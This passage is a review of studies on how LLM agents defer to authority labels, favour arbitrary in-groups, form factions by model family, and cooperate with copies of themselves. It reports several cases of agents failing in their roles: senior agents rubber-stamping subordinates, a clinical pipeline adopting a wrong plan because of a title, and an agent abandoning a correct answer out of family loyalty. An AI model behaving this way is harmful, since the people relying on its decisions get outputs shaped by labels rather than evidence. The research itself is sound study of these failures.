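When the agent's own standing was unstated, conformity was 20.0% with an audited majority and 8.0% with an unaudited one. A safety audit isn't evidence that an agent can solve a logic puzzle, so most of this difference looks like deference. The audited version is a better test than the one that used the label "unaligned", because a model might reasonably suspect an unaligned system of lying.

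Arbitrary group labels had a similar effect. Agents assigned to Group Blue adopted a wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from Blue peers and 4.2% when it came from Green peers. Soffer and colleagues conclude that reasoning removed most of the identity effects, because conformity to both own-group and other-group majorities moved closer to the rate without labels. But across the three types of group they tested, reasoning agents still followed their own group 8.1% of the time and the other group 5.6%, a statistically clear difference. The researchers didn't repeat the credential test with reasoning.

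### Experts, employers and an experienced clinician

An expert's title is harder to interpret than a safety label because it is relevant to the question. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) paired an agent with one peer, which gave the answer that the agent rated second most likely. They varied the peer's description and measured the flip rate, the share of all questions on which the agent changed its answer.

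| Description of the peer | Flip rate |
| --- | --- |
| Expert in the question's field | 55% |
| Expert in another field | 48% |
| Graduate degree | 51% |
| High school diploma | 46% |
| Employer | 54% |
| Employee | 52% |

The gap between employer and employee was small, and it reversed on opinion questions. The plausibility of the peer's answer mattered more than any of these titles. In a test without titles, agents changed their answers 48% of the time when the peer gave the agents' own second choice, and 29% of the time when the peer gave the answer they thought least likely.

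The flip rate includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, so these figures don't separate deference from sensible use of expertise. Cho and colleagues also found that agents flipped more when the prompt listed disagreeing peers before agreeing ones. A study of standing should therefore fix or randomise the order.

A much larger effect appeared in a simulated clinic. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, passed a patient's case through five agents in turn:

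1. The first added risk scores.
2. The second applied clinical guidelines and recommended Plan A, which the experiment treated as correct.
3. The third, a senior clinician prompted to have strong biases, recommended Plan B.
4. The fourth checked for allergies, dosing errors and other procedural problems.
5. The fifth wrote the final treatment plan.

The final plan was wrong in 0 of 10 runs when the prompts for the last two agents didn't mention the clinician's experience. It was wrong in all 10 runs when those prompts described the clinician as highly experienced, even though they also included a warning that authorities can be mistaken.

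The fifth agent read the fourth's output, so one agent's deference could decide the result, and the ten runs aren't ten separate tests of deference. The fourth agent had instructions to check procedure and add no clinical reasoning of its own, which left it little basis for rejecting Plan B. The experiment shows that one description can reverse a pipeline's decision, but not how often this would happen with other cases or prompts. A useful follow-up would be to describe the guidelines agent as highly experienced too, and see whether the last two agents then base their decisions on the evidence again.

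### Whether senior agents check what they receive

Subordinates can also sway a superior. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a moderator had to choose between two fixes for a faulty phone. Its prompt favoured one fix, while seven of the ten agents reporting to it backed the other. The moderator switched in three of four runs when the majority was right and in all four when the majority was wrong. Eight runs are too few to show whether the moderator could tell a good majority from a bad one.

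In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They gave eight models senior roles in three institutions and wrote the subordinates' material in advance. One prompt gave only the role and the task, and another added the role's duties.

| Senior role | Material from below | Failure counted | Role and task only | Duties added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
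| Programme chair of a conference | Three vague reviews against the paper's real outcome, one detailed review for it | The decision follows the vague majority | 48% | 28% |
| Judge | Arguments from both sides, one containing a false fact that the case record contradicts | The ruling repeats the false fact | About 3% | About 3% |
| Chair of a parliamentary committee | Witnesses' claims, each with two stated limitations | A claim the report cites has lost both limitations | 47% | 33% |

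Deference explains only part of the 48%, since a chair might disagree with a paper's real outcome after reading the paper. When Xie and colleagues showed the models the papers without reviews, the models chose against the real outcome 31% of the time, so the reviews added about 17 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 followed the vague majority in 20% of decisions, no more than its choices without reviews would predict. GLM-5.3 followed it in 71%, 47 points more than predicted.

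An area chair, the first of two senior agents, read everything and made a recommendation. The second, a programme chair, could read the same files before deciding. With the basic prompt, the programme chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases.

Stating the duties removed the vague majority's average effect on chairs. It also made chairs less likely to follow a majority of detailed reviews that agreed with the real outcome (91%, down from 99%), so part of the improvement may come from a general reluctance to side with majorities. To detect this reluctance, a designer needs a condition in which the majority is right.

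The judges' low error rate doesn't prove that they checked the record, because the models may have remembered these real Supreme Court cases. The duties did make judges openly correct the false fact more often, in 25% of rulings instead of 9%.

The figures for witnesses' limitations depend heavily on how strictly one reads the reports. When three people labelled a sample, their estimates of the loss ranged from 14% to 85%. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the rates, because two of the three people's labels showed the improvement, as did their majority verdict.

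None of the three tests gave the same material to an agent without a senior role, so Xie and colleagues measured how well senior agents did their jobs but not whether seniority affected their performance. Running the same task with the agent described as an independent reader would test this.

### A manager's power to send work back

A superior can also ask for changes, which may or may not improve the work. In September 2026, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand tested this in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* with reports on 43 gaming laptops. Two teams wrote about each laptop, each with a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. Each role ran on the same model in both teams. The hierarchical team's manager could reject work and order a revision up to twice per report, while the flat team's manager could only comment. Neither could punish anyone, unlike the managers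 in the token games.

Five models judged the reports on a scale from 1 to 5. The flat team's reports scored higher for usefulness, at 4.72 against 4.62, and slightly higher for writing. The effect sizes, calculated as the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences, were 0.42 for usefulness and 0.34 for writing. The usefulness result held whichever judge the researchers left out, but the writing result did not always stay statistically significant. The hierarchical team also used 51.5% more tokens.

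The hierarchical team's first drafts were about as long as the flat team's reports and hedged about as much. Revision added words such as "may" and "could", and the final hierarchical reports contained 53% more of them than the flat ones. The typical revision kept 88% of the previous draft, so the writers seem to have responded to criticism by softening their claims instead of rethinking them.

Within the hierarchical team, each revision the manager ordered was associated with a 0.14-point drop in writing quality. Managers may have sent back the weaker drafts, which would produce the same pattern. The drop halved when the researchers left out three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision.

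Agachan and colleagues describe the teams as differing in a single link of authority, but the hierarchical team's manager also read all the work so far, while the flat team's manager read only the latest output. More importantly, no flat team revised its report, so the harm could come from revising itself. A third team, whose writer revises after a peer's suggestion, would show whether being ordered to revise matters.

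It is also unclear whether people would notice the difference. Two human readers compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 choices that weren't ties. One reader mostly preferred the flat team's reports, and the other mostly preferred the hierarchical team's.

The researchers conclude that a manager should have this power when it can verify the work, for example by finding a missing section or a false specification. Their experiment couldn't test this, because 85 of the 86 reports already had every specification right. A follow-up could plant errors in the first drafts and compare managers that have a fact-checking tool with managers that rely only on their own judgment.

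### When an agent should defer

An agent that never defers to others has a conformity rate of zero, but it also never learns from a better-informed peer. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time on questions with two options, its peer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the peer is right in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases, and only the agent is right in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. When they disagree, the peer is therefore right 36/42 = 86% of the time, so the agent should switch to the peer's answer.

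The same reasoning can justify following a majority. Suppose an agent and seven peers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. When all seven peers give one answer and the agent gives another, the peers are right about 92% of the time. If the peers always make the same mistakes, they count as one peer and the chance falls to 50%. Agents running on the same model may be close to this case, so a unanimous group of copies deserves much less weight than the same number of independent peers.

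A fair test therefore needs both questions the peers get right and questions they get wrong, as in BenchForm. Qwen2 72B scored 69.1% alone, 85.2% with six correct peers and 51.6% with six wrong ones. If the peers are right in a share *q* of cases, its expected score is 85.2*q* + 51.6(1 − *q*), which exceeds 69.1 when *q* is above 0.52. Listening to its peers would therefore help Qwen2 if they are right more than about half the time, provided they are no more error-prone on the questions Qwen2 finds hard. This benefit can't be seen from the share of right answers Qwen2 abandoned (28.9%) alone.

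To defer well, an agent has to know which peers are reliable. Training can teach this by giving each peer a different accuracy, showing the agent how each peer did on earlier questions, and rewarding only correct final answers. The peers' titles should be unrelated to their accuracy, so that the agent learns to use their records instead. A test can then keep a peer's current answer the same and swap a good record for a bad one. A well-trained agent should follow the peer more often when the record is good, regardless of the peer's title.

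Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) tried a related approach in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, using quiz games in which peers varied in reliability and the agent could see past rounds. Of the methods they compared, reinforcement learning (training by reward) performed best overall but made the models less robust to social influence. Agents that learn to use good advice may become easier to mislead, so the test after training should include a peer that builds an excellent record and then starts giving wrong answers.

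## Dividing agents into groups and giving them a shared history

An arbitrary label can change whose answers an agent adopts. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, agents in Group Blue followed wrong answers far more often when they came from Blue peers than when they came from Green peers. Those agents had never dealt with their peers before. In a longer study, agents also see how members of each group behave, so favouritism could come from the label, from that history or from both.

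Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the two using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each main experiment placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square, and went as follows:

1. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between two others, one from its own group and one from the other group.
2. The harness added each allocation to the logs of the agents involved, along with everyone's group.
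3. After the ten rounds, each agent made a series of one-shot decisions, again dividing points between a member of its own group and an outsider. These were separate calls, so no decision could influence the next.

Chen varied whether the prompt for a one-shot decision included the log and whether it showed the group labels. In one version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points. In the other, it could keep some, so giving more left it with fewer points.

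### The cue effect and the history effect

Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives to the member of its own group minus the number it gives to the outsider. Chen's two main measures are differences in favouritism:

- **Cue effect:** favouritism with labels but no history, minus favouritism with neither.
- **History effect:** favouritism with labels and history, minus favouritism with labels alone.

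For gpt-4.1-mini, the cue effect was 6.23 points when the agent could not keep points for itself and 1.84 when it could. The history effect rose from 0.42 to 3.77. Total favouritism, the sum of the two effects, therefore changed much less than either one, falling from 6.65 to 5.61. When the agent could not keep points, it gave most of them to its own group on the basis of the label alone, which left little room for history to add anything.

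The table shows both effects for ten of the models.

| Model | Giving free: cue effect | Giving free: history effect | Giving costly: cue effect | Giving costly: history effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.55 | −1.26 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| gpt-4o | 3.80 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 2.45 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
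| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

According to Chen, every earlier one-shot experiment of this kind with language models used free giving, so those experiments may have greatly overstated the effect of a label.

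Chen's effects are measured in points, so they depend on how much agents give as well as on how they divide it. Most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a history, but at most 2.8 with one. An agent that always gives three quarters of its donation to its own group would show favouritism of 2 points when it donates four points and 5 when it donates ten. If a history only raised its donation from four points to ten, the measured history effect would therefore be 3 points, even though the agent divided its donation in the same way. Reporting the share of donated points that went to the agent's own group would separate generosity from favouritism.

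The size of the history effect also depends on how the prompt is worded. Rewriting the task in plain prose reduced gpt-4.1-mini's effect from 3.77 to −0.10. For the nine strongest models, the effect stayed above 2 in all four wordings Chen tried.

Two models reached their full history effect after two rounds, while four others were still becoming more partial after ten. A study with a short history could therefore rank models by how quickly they respond to it. The effect also extended to newcomers whom the agent knew only by their label. On gpt-4.1-mini, it was 3.49 points, nearly as large as for familiar agents.

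### Scripted histories

After live histories, gpt-6-astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split their points almost evenly. For gpt-6-astra, 590 of 592 replies were exact five-five splits. These models may not respond to group history, or they may never have produced a biased history to respond to.

To find out, Chen wrote the ten rounds in advance. In the polarised script, each group favoured itself. In the even script, everyone split the points equally, and in the reversed script, the agent's own group favoured the other one. In a fourth script, the groups favoured themselves, but the candidate from the agent's own group had never given the agent more than 2 points out of ten, while the outsider had always given it at least 8. The table shows favouritism in decisions where agents could keep points.

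| Model | Polarised | Even | Reversed | Group against individual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 | 0.64 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
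| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

An even history nearly eliminated favouritism, and a reversed history made all 18 models favour the other group. Greater generosity can't explain why the favoured group changed, so the reversal is stronger evidence for the influence of history than the live rounds are.

The polarised script also produced strong favouritism in gpt-6-astra and Sonnet 5.5. Their even splits after live play therefore reflected the even histories they had created. Opus 5.5, by contrast, followed a history of generosity to outsiders but hardly followed one of favouritism towards its own group.

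In live play, then, the label can affect the history. If agents slightly favour their own label in the first round, that favouritism enters the logs, and later decisions can build on it. The cue effect would miss this because it measures only the label's direct influence. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which label bias in only some agents can divide a whole population.

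Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they have observed in their group, but reciprocity would explain much of the same evidence. The logs mainly record what an agent gave and received, so its own group has treated it well in the polarised history and badly in the reversed one. An agent that repaid good treatment would produce both results. Reciprocity can't explain why most models still showed favouritism when the log contained only their own past allocations, but a habit of repeating earlier choices could. A designer could test for conformity more directly by showing the agent a log of exchanges in which it took no part.

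### When a group member has a bad record

When the script made an outsider generous and a member of the model's own group stingy, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, and the four smallest gave more to the group member. Chen hid the group labels in this test. Showing them moved gpt-4.1's favouritism towards its own group from −1.62 to about 0.5, so a visible label can outweigh a partner's record of generosity even in a model that otherwise goes by that record.

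An agent with a log can use names to look up everyone's group, even when group labels are hidden. After a live history, agents still favoured their own group when the decision prompt showed only names, which an earlier study had interpreted as a lasting group bias. When Chen replaced the names with new aliases, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. A condition without labels therefore needs new names as well.

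### Repairing a betrayal

Chen also tested how agents respond when their own group betrays them. Two named members targeted the agent for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. Afterwards, one of four things happened: the two apologised, they returned the points they had taken, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing was done. Fifteen rounds after the betrayal, the agents rated how strongly they identified with each group on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the rating for their own group minus the rating for the other.

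| Model | Nothing | Apology | Points returned | Public reprimand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| gpt-5.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| gpt-6-astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. Allocations followed the same order on gpt-5.6-terra, where favouritism towards the agent's own group was 2.3 points when nothing was done, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand. Strong models still gave the two culprits almost nothing in every case.

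Chen interprets the reprimand as a signal of the group's norm. But the reprimand also came from more agents than the apology did, and from the members who had gone along with the betrayal. Their change of behaviour might have restored trust regardless of what they said. Testing an apology from these bystanders, or a reprimand from the other group, would help to show which of these factors restored trust.

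In Chen's study, the agents' questionnaire answers sometimes didn't match their choices. When the other group did the persecuting and a neutral third group was available, no gpt-4.1 agent said it would leave its group, yet every one gave up 3 of its 10 points to leave. A study of loyalty should therefore include at least one choice that requires the agent to give something up.

### Factions among agents with the same model name

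In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels disrupt groups that, unlike Chen's, have a common goal. They placed 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models in two games. In Leader Election, a group succeeds if at least 75% of the agents vote for the same candidate within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, agents vote to remove one another and succeed if few enough remain. In both games, all the agents succeed or fail together, and none gains from supporting its own family.

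The prompts gave the agents their true family names, shuffled family names, colours or no labels. The researchers then looked for factions in the pattern of agreement:

1. In each round, every agent votes and sends its vote, with a message, to two peers of its choice.
2. For each sender and recipient, the researchers count how often the recipient's next vote matches the one it received. If one agent writes to another in four rounds and the recipient then votes the same way three times, the link between them has a count of 3 and an agreement rate of 0.75.
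3. An algorithm uses the counts to find clusters of agents that are closely linked.
4. A score called adjusted mutual information compares these clusters with the labels. It is about 0 if they match no better than chance and 1 if they are identical.

For a pattern to count as a faction, agents with the same label also had to agree more often, on average, than agents with different labels. The table gives the cluster scores for groups of nine agents, three from each family.

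| Labels in the prompt | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Colours matching the families | Colours shown | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.28 | 0.95 |
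| Shuffled colours | True families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

When the names were shuffled, the clusters matched the names in the prompt much more closely than they matched the actual models, so a shared writing style can't be the main cause. The reputation of the model families isn't necessary either, since agents also formed factions when they were labelled with colours.

The agreement rates partly reflect whom agents contact, because the researchers count a pair that never communicated as zero. Agents that wrote only to peers with their own label would look like a faction even if they were equally willing to follow outsiders. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore also measured how much probability each model gave to repeating a peer's vote. In the 12-agent games, this probability was higher for peers with the same visible label, so the choice of contacts doesn't fully explain the factions.

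### What the factions cost

On average, showing true family names reduced success from 96% to 81% and increased rounds by 30% and tokens by 55%. The effect varied widely between games.

| Game | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true names | Tokens without labels | Tokens with true names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 91,000 | 161,000 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 114,000 | 208,000 |
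| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 216,000 | 403,000 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 88.7% | 166,000 | 227,000 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 82.5% | 50% | 219,000 | 295,000 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 623,000 | 711,000 |
| Science questions | 9 | 81.8% | 75% | 316,000 | 346,000 |
| Science questions | 12 | 72.2% | 64.1% | 395,000 | 430,000 |

The average success rates leave out the science questions and the 25-agent Exclusion game, which almost no group completed. Harm is reported only for family names, so colours may produce factions without doing as much damage.

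In the science version, the agents elect a leader whose answer becomes the group's. One Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, on the grounds that Qwen models are usually reliable. A round later, the first agent switched to the wrong answer, which the group eventually submitted.

Besides favouritism, the need to coordinate may help explain the factions. Agents in Leader Election need to agree on one candidate but have little basis for choosing, so labels give them an easy way to coordinate, and each family may settle on a different candidate. This can't be the whole explanation, because factions also formed over the science questions, where agents could compare answers and reasoning. A further test could check whether agents rely less on labels when the candidates have different track records.

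These results fit Chen's finding that labels have their largest direct effect when agents lose nothing by showing favouritism. Voting for an agent of the same family does not harm the voter personally, although it may harm the group later. Penalising agents for such votes would show whether the factions persist.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend keeping model names out of the agents' prompts while leaving them available to the software that assigns the work. Revealing model names changed nothing in Seyedin and colleagues' token game, where cooperation was already near its maximum. That game also couldn't have shown factions, because its five agents all came from different model families and the researchers didn't measure who agreed with whom. A test for factions needs at least two agents with each label and a record of whom each agent supports.

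### Group loyalty against facts

Agents may also disregard a correct answer because of who gives it. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defined groups by similarity of persona instead of an arbitrary label. An agent answered a question alone, then saw answers from one peer with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona, and answered again. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, when one peer's persona was almost the same as the agent's and the other's was unrelated.

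| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

A correct answer from the similar peer raised GPT-4o's score by 34 percentage points, while one from the dissimilar peer raised it by only 5. When the two peers differed least in similarity, the score was almost the same whichever peer was right (72.9% against 71.9%).

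The agents may have been judging expertise as well as showing loyalty. In the paper's example, the agent is a software engineer, the similar peer is a data scientist who values analytical thinking, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition. A software engineer has a reason to trust the data scientist on a logic problem, regardless of how similar they are. Making the agent an artist too would test this explanation. If it preferred the other artist's answer to the same problem, expertise couldn't be the reason.

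The competition between the two peers probably enlarged the effect. When GPT-4o saw a single peer give a wrong answer, its error rate rose by 20 percentage points if the peer was similar and by 14 if it was dissimilar. The prompts also told agents to answer without showing reasoning, which may have made them rely more on identity. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, reasoning before answering removed most of the effect of group membership.

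Soffer and colleagues' tests avoid the problem of expertise, because the ways they grouped agents included colour and model family. Averaged over three kinds of group, agents adopted a wrong answer from a majority of their own group 16.7% of the time. This rose to 21.4% when a member of the other group gave the right answer.

In Lei and colleagues' experiment, hiding the peers' personas brought the preference for the similar peer close to zero. If the agents need to know one another's backgrounds, a designer can instead tell them to judge each answer on its correctness and ignore their similarity to the peer who gave it. This reduced the bias more than having the agent argue for and against each answer or consult two imaginary advisers.

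### Competition between teams

Rivalry with another group might make agents more cooperative within their own. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this with six agents playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They compared repeated play without teams, competition between two teams of three, and a combination in which agents played with both teammates and rivals. The last three columns show how often each model cooperated.

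| Condition | Opponents | Goal in the prompt | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 reasoning | Cogito 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated play | All five others | Highest personal score | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Team competition | Three rivals | Highest team score | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Both | Two teammates and three rivals | Highest team and personal score | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly with their teammates. Cogito cooperated most in the condition with rivals only, and it also scored lowest on the researchers' test of how well the models understood the game. These are early results from small models, with five tournaments per condition.

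The goal in the prompt could explain much of the increase even if rivalry had no effect. When two teammates both cooperate, their team earns 6 points, 3 each. The team earns 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. The part of the goal about team score therefore gives an agent no reason to defect against a teammate.

The same problem affects the first round of each match, when the prompt hid the opponent's identity. Qwen3 cooperated in 39% of first rounds in the combined condition, compared with 26% or 27% in the others. But the combined condition was the only one where an unknown opponent could be a teammate, which gave an agent with a team goal a reason to try cooperating.

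To isolate the effect of rivalry, a researcher could keep the teams, opponents and payoffs the same in every tournament and tell every agent to earn as much as possible for itself and its team. In half the tournaments, the researcher would also announce that the higher-scoring team wins. If agents cooperate with their teammates equally often with and without the announcement, the shared goal is enough to explain their cooperation.

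## Telling an agent who its partner is

A prompt can also describe one particular partner. It might state that the partner is a copy of the agent, a human or the agent's sister, or that the two will play again in the next round. This can change how much the agent values the partner's payoff, or what it expects the partner to do. For example, an agent that offers more money to a human may be generous, or may expect humans to reject low offers.

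### Similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They told each model how similar its partner's decision-making was to its own, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and that the partner could also see this score. Each model answered ten times at each score, giving its probability of cooperating.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises |
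| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From 0% to 100%, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From 0% to 100%, over several score levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From 0% to 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

The first six models reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

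The switching models seem to have worked out what would earn them the most. In their reasoning, they regularly considered their own payoff and rarely the total for both players. They also responded to the size of the gains. When the researchers raised what the partner gained from cooperation from 2 points to 5 or 10, while the agent still gave up 1, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once the score reached 10% to 30%.

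The choices alone don't prove that the models were forecasting their partner's move. If an agent valued its partner's points at 20% of its own, it would also give up 1 point once the partner gained more than 5. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting the agent give up 1 point so that a partner who makes no choice gains 2. If a high score still made agents more generous, forecasting couldn't be the reason.

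Some models also responded to scores that carried no information. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when the prompt stated only that a score existed but was unavailable. In another test, the prompt attributed the score to a comparison of random die rolls or coin tosses, and Gemini and Claude reacted much as they did to scores from real tests. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the random scores but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

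Claude's peak at 80% also depended on the wording. Its cooperation rose steadily when the prompt named the test behind the score, and it always defected when the prompt gave the percentage by which the agents differed. A study that uses similarity scores should therefore include a random score and at least one other wording.

Another problem is that real scores depend on which questions the researcher compares. Kundu and colleagues calculated how often pairs of models gave the same answers on several benchmarks, then showed the models these scores before they played. Scores based on moral dilemmas led to an average payoff of 1.73, where mutual cooperation earns 2 and mutual defection earns 1. Scores based on very hard exam questions, on which the models often disagreed, led to an average of 1.02.

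### The similarity equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, a player who considers a new strategy assumes that the other player's strategy stays the same. In Kundu and colleagues' version, the partner switches to the same new strategy with probability *b* and otherwise keeps its old one. A pair of identical strategies is an equilibrium if neither player expects to gain from switching. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0, while at *b* = 1 both players choose whichever shared strategy earns them the most.

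Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and *b* is the probability that if one player shifts, its partner shifts too. If both players are cooperating, a player that shifts to defecting gets 1 if its partner also shifts and 5 if not. Its expected payoff is *b* + 5(1 − *b*) = 5 − 4*b*, which is no better than its current 3 when *b* is at least 1/2. If both are defecting, a player that shifts to cooperating gets 3 if its partner also shifts and 0 if not. Its expected payoff is 3*b*, which is no better than its current 1 when *b* is at most 1/3.

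These bounds change if players can also use mixed strategies, which choose between actions at random. Suppose both players cooperate and one considers defecting with a small probability *e*. The partner would then defect with probability *be*. Because the two players randomise separately, they would almost never defect in the same game, so there are two main effects:

- With probability close to *e*, the player defects alone and gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2.
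- With probability close to *be*, the partner defects alone and the player gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3.

The small shift benefits the player if 2 is greater than 3*b*, so mutual cooperation is stable only when *b* is at least 2/3. Starting from mutual defection, a player that occasionally cooperates loses 1 when only it cooperates and gains 4 when only its partner does. Mutual defection is therefore stable only when *b* is at most 1/4.

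| Shifts allowed | Mutual defection is stable | Mutual cooperation is stable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure only | *b* up to 1/3 | *b* from 1/2 |
| Pure and mixed | *b* up to 1/4 | *b* from 2/3 |

When *b* is between 1/4 and 2/3, each player cooperates with probability (4*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*) in equilibrium. At *b* = 1/2, both cooperate two thirds of the time. With Kundu and colleagues' payoffs, all four bounds in the table would be 1/2, so their theory predicts a sudden switch, whereas the switch should be gradual in a study with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

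The score in the prompt need not equal *b*, because a model has to decide what "60% similar" implies about its partner's choice. Most of the models that switched needed a score above 50% before they cooperated fully. Gemini switched sharply at 50%, as the theory predicts, when the researchers set its reasoning effort to high.

The theory's predictions were less accurate with three players. In the public goods game, the bound is again 1/2, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time and Claude never cooperated at all. The researchers point out that at 50% similarity, the chance that both partners follow is only 25%. However, contributions add up, so an agent can benefit even if only one partner follows.

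### Evidential and causal reasoning

Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy for this reason. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome. Here that is cooperating, because an exact copy will probably make the same choice, and the agent gets 3 if both cooperate but 1 if both defect. Causal decision theory considers only what the action brings about. It recommends defecting, because the agent's choice has no effect on the copy's and defecting earns more whatever the copy does. Both sides can accept that the two choices are correlated, but they disagree about whether the agent should take account of that correlation when its choice doesn't affect the copy's.

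The models gave both kinds of reasoning in their answers. At a score of 100%, GPT-5.4 mini argued that defecting was the dominant action and that both players would therefore defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 argued similarly at 100%, but in one answer at 80% it calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 points on average and defecting 1.4. This difference may explain why Haiku cooperated less at the highest scores. A model that defects against its copy hasn't necessarily misunderstood the game, so researchers shouldn't score its choice as an error.

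Newer models may cooperate with copies more often. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

### Copies, namesakes and predictable strangers

If agents cooperate with copies of themselves because they expect the copies to make the same choice, they should cooperate just as much with a stranger who reasons the same way. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. This suggests that they responded to the correlation and gave no extra weight to their copy's payoff.

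Agents may also detect that their choices correlate with a partner's without being given a score. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that agents that planned ahead settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The researchers propose that an agent infers from its partner's behaviour that the two are alike, then treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the partner will cooperate.

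Naming the partner's model is a less reliable way to suggest similarity. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of different models played a 20-round public goods game with 10 points per round. Some prompts described the partner as another AI agent, and others falsely gave it the agent's own model name. The table shows how many more points per round agents contributed when told the partner shared their model name. In each pair, both agents had the same goal.

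| Model | First wording, collective goal | First wording, selfish goal | Second wording, collective goal | Second wording, selfish goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 235B | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

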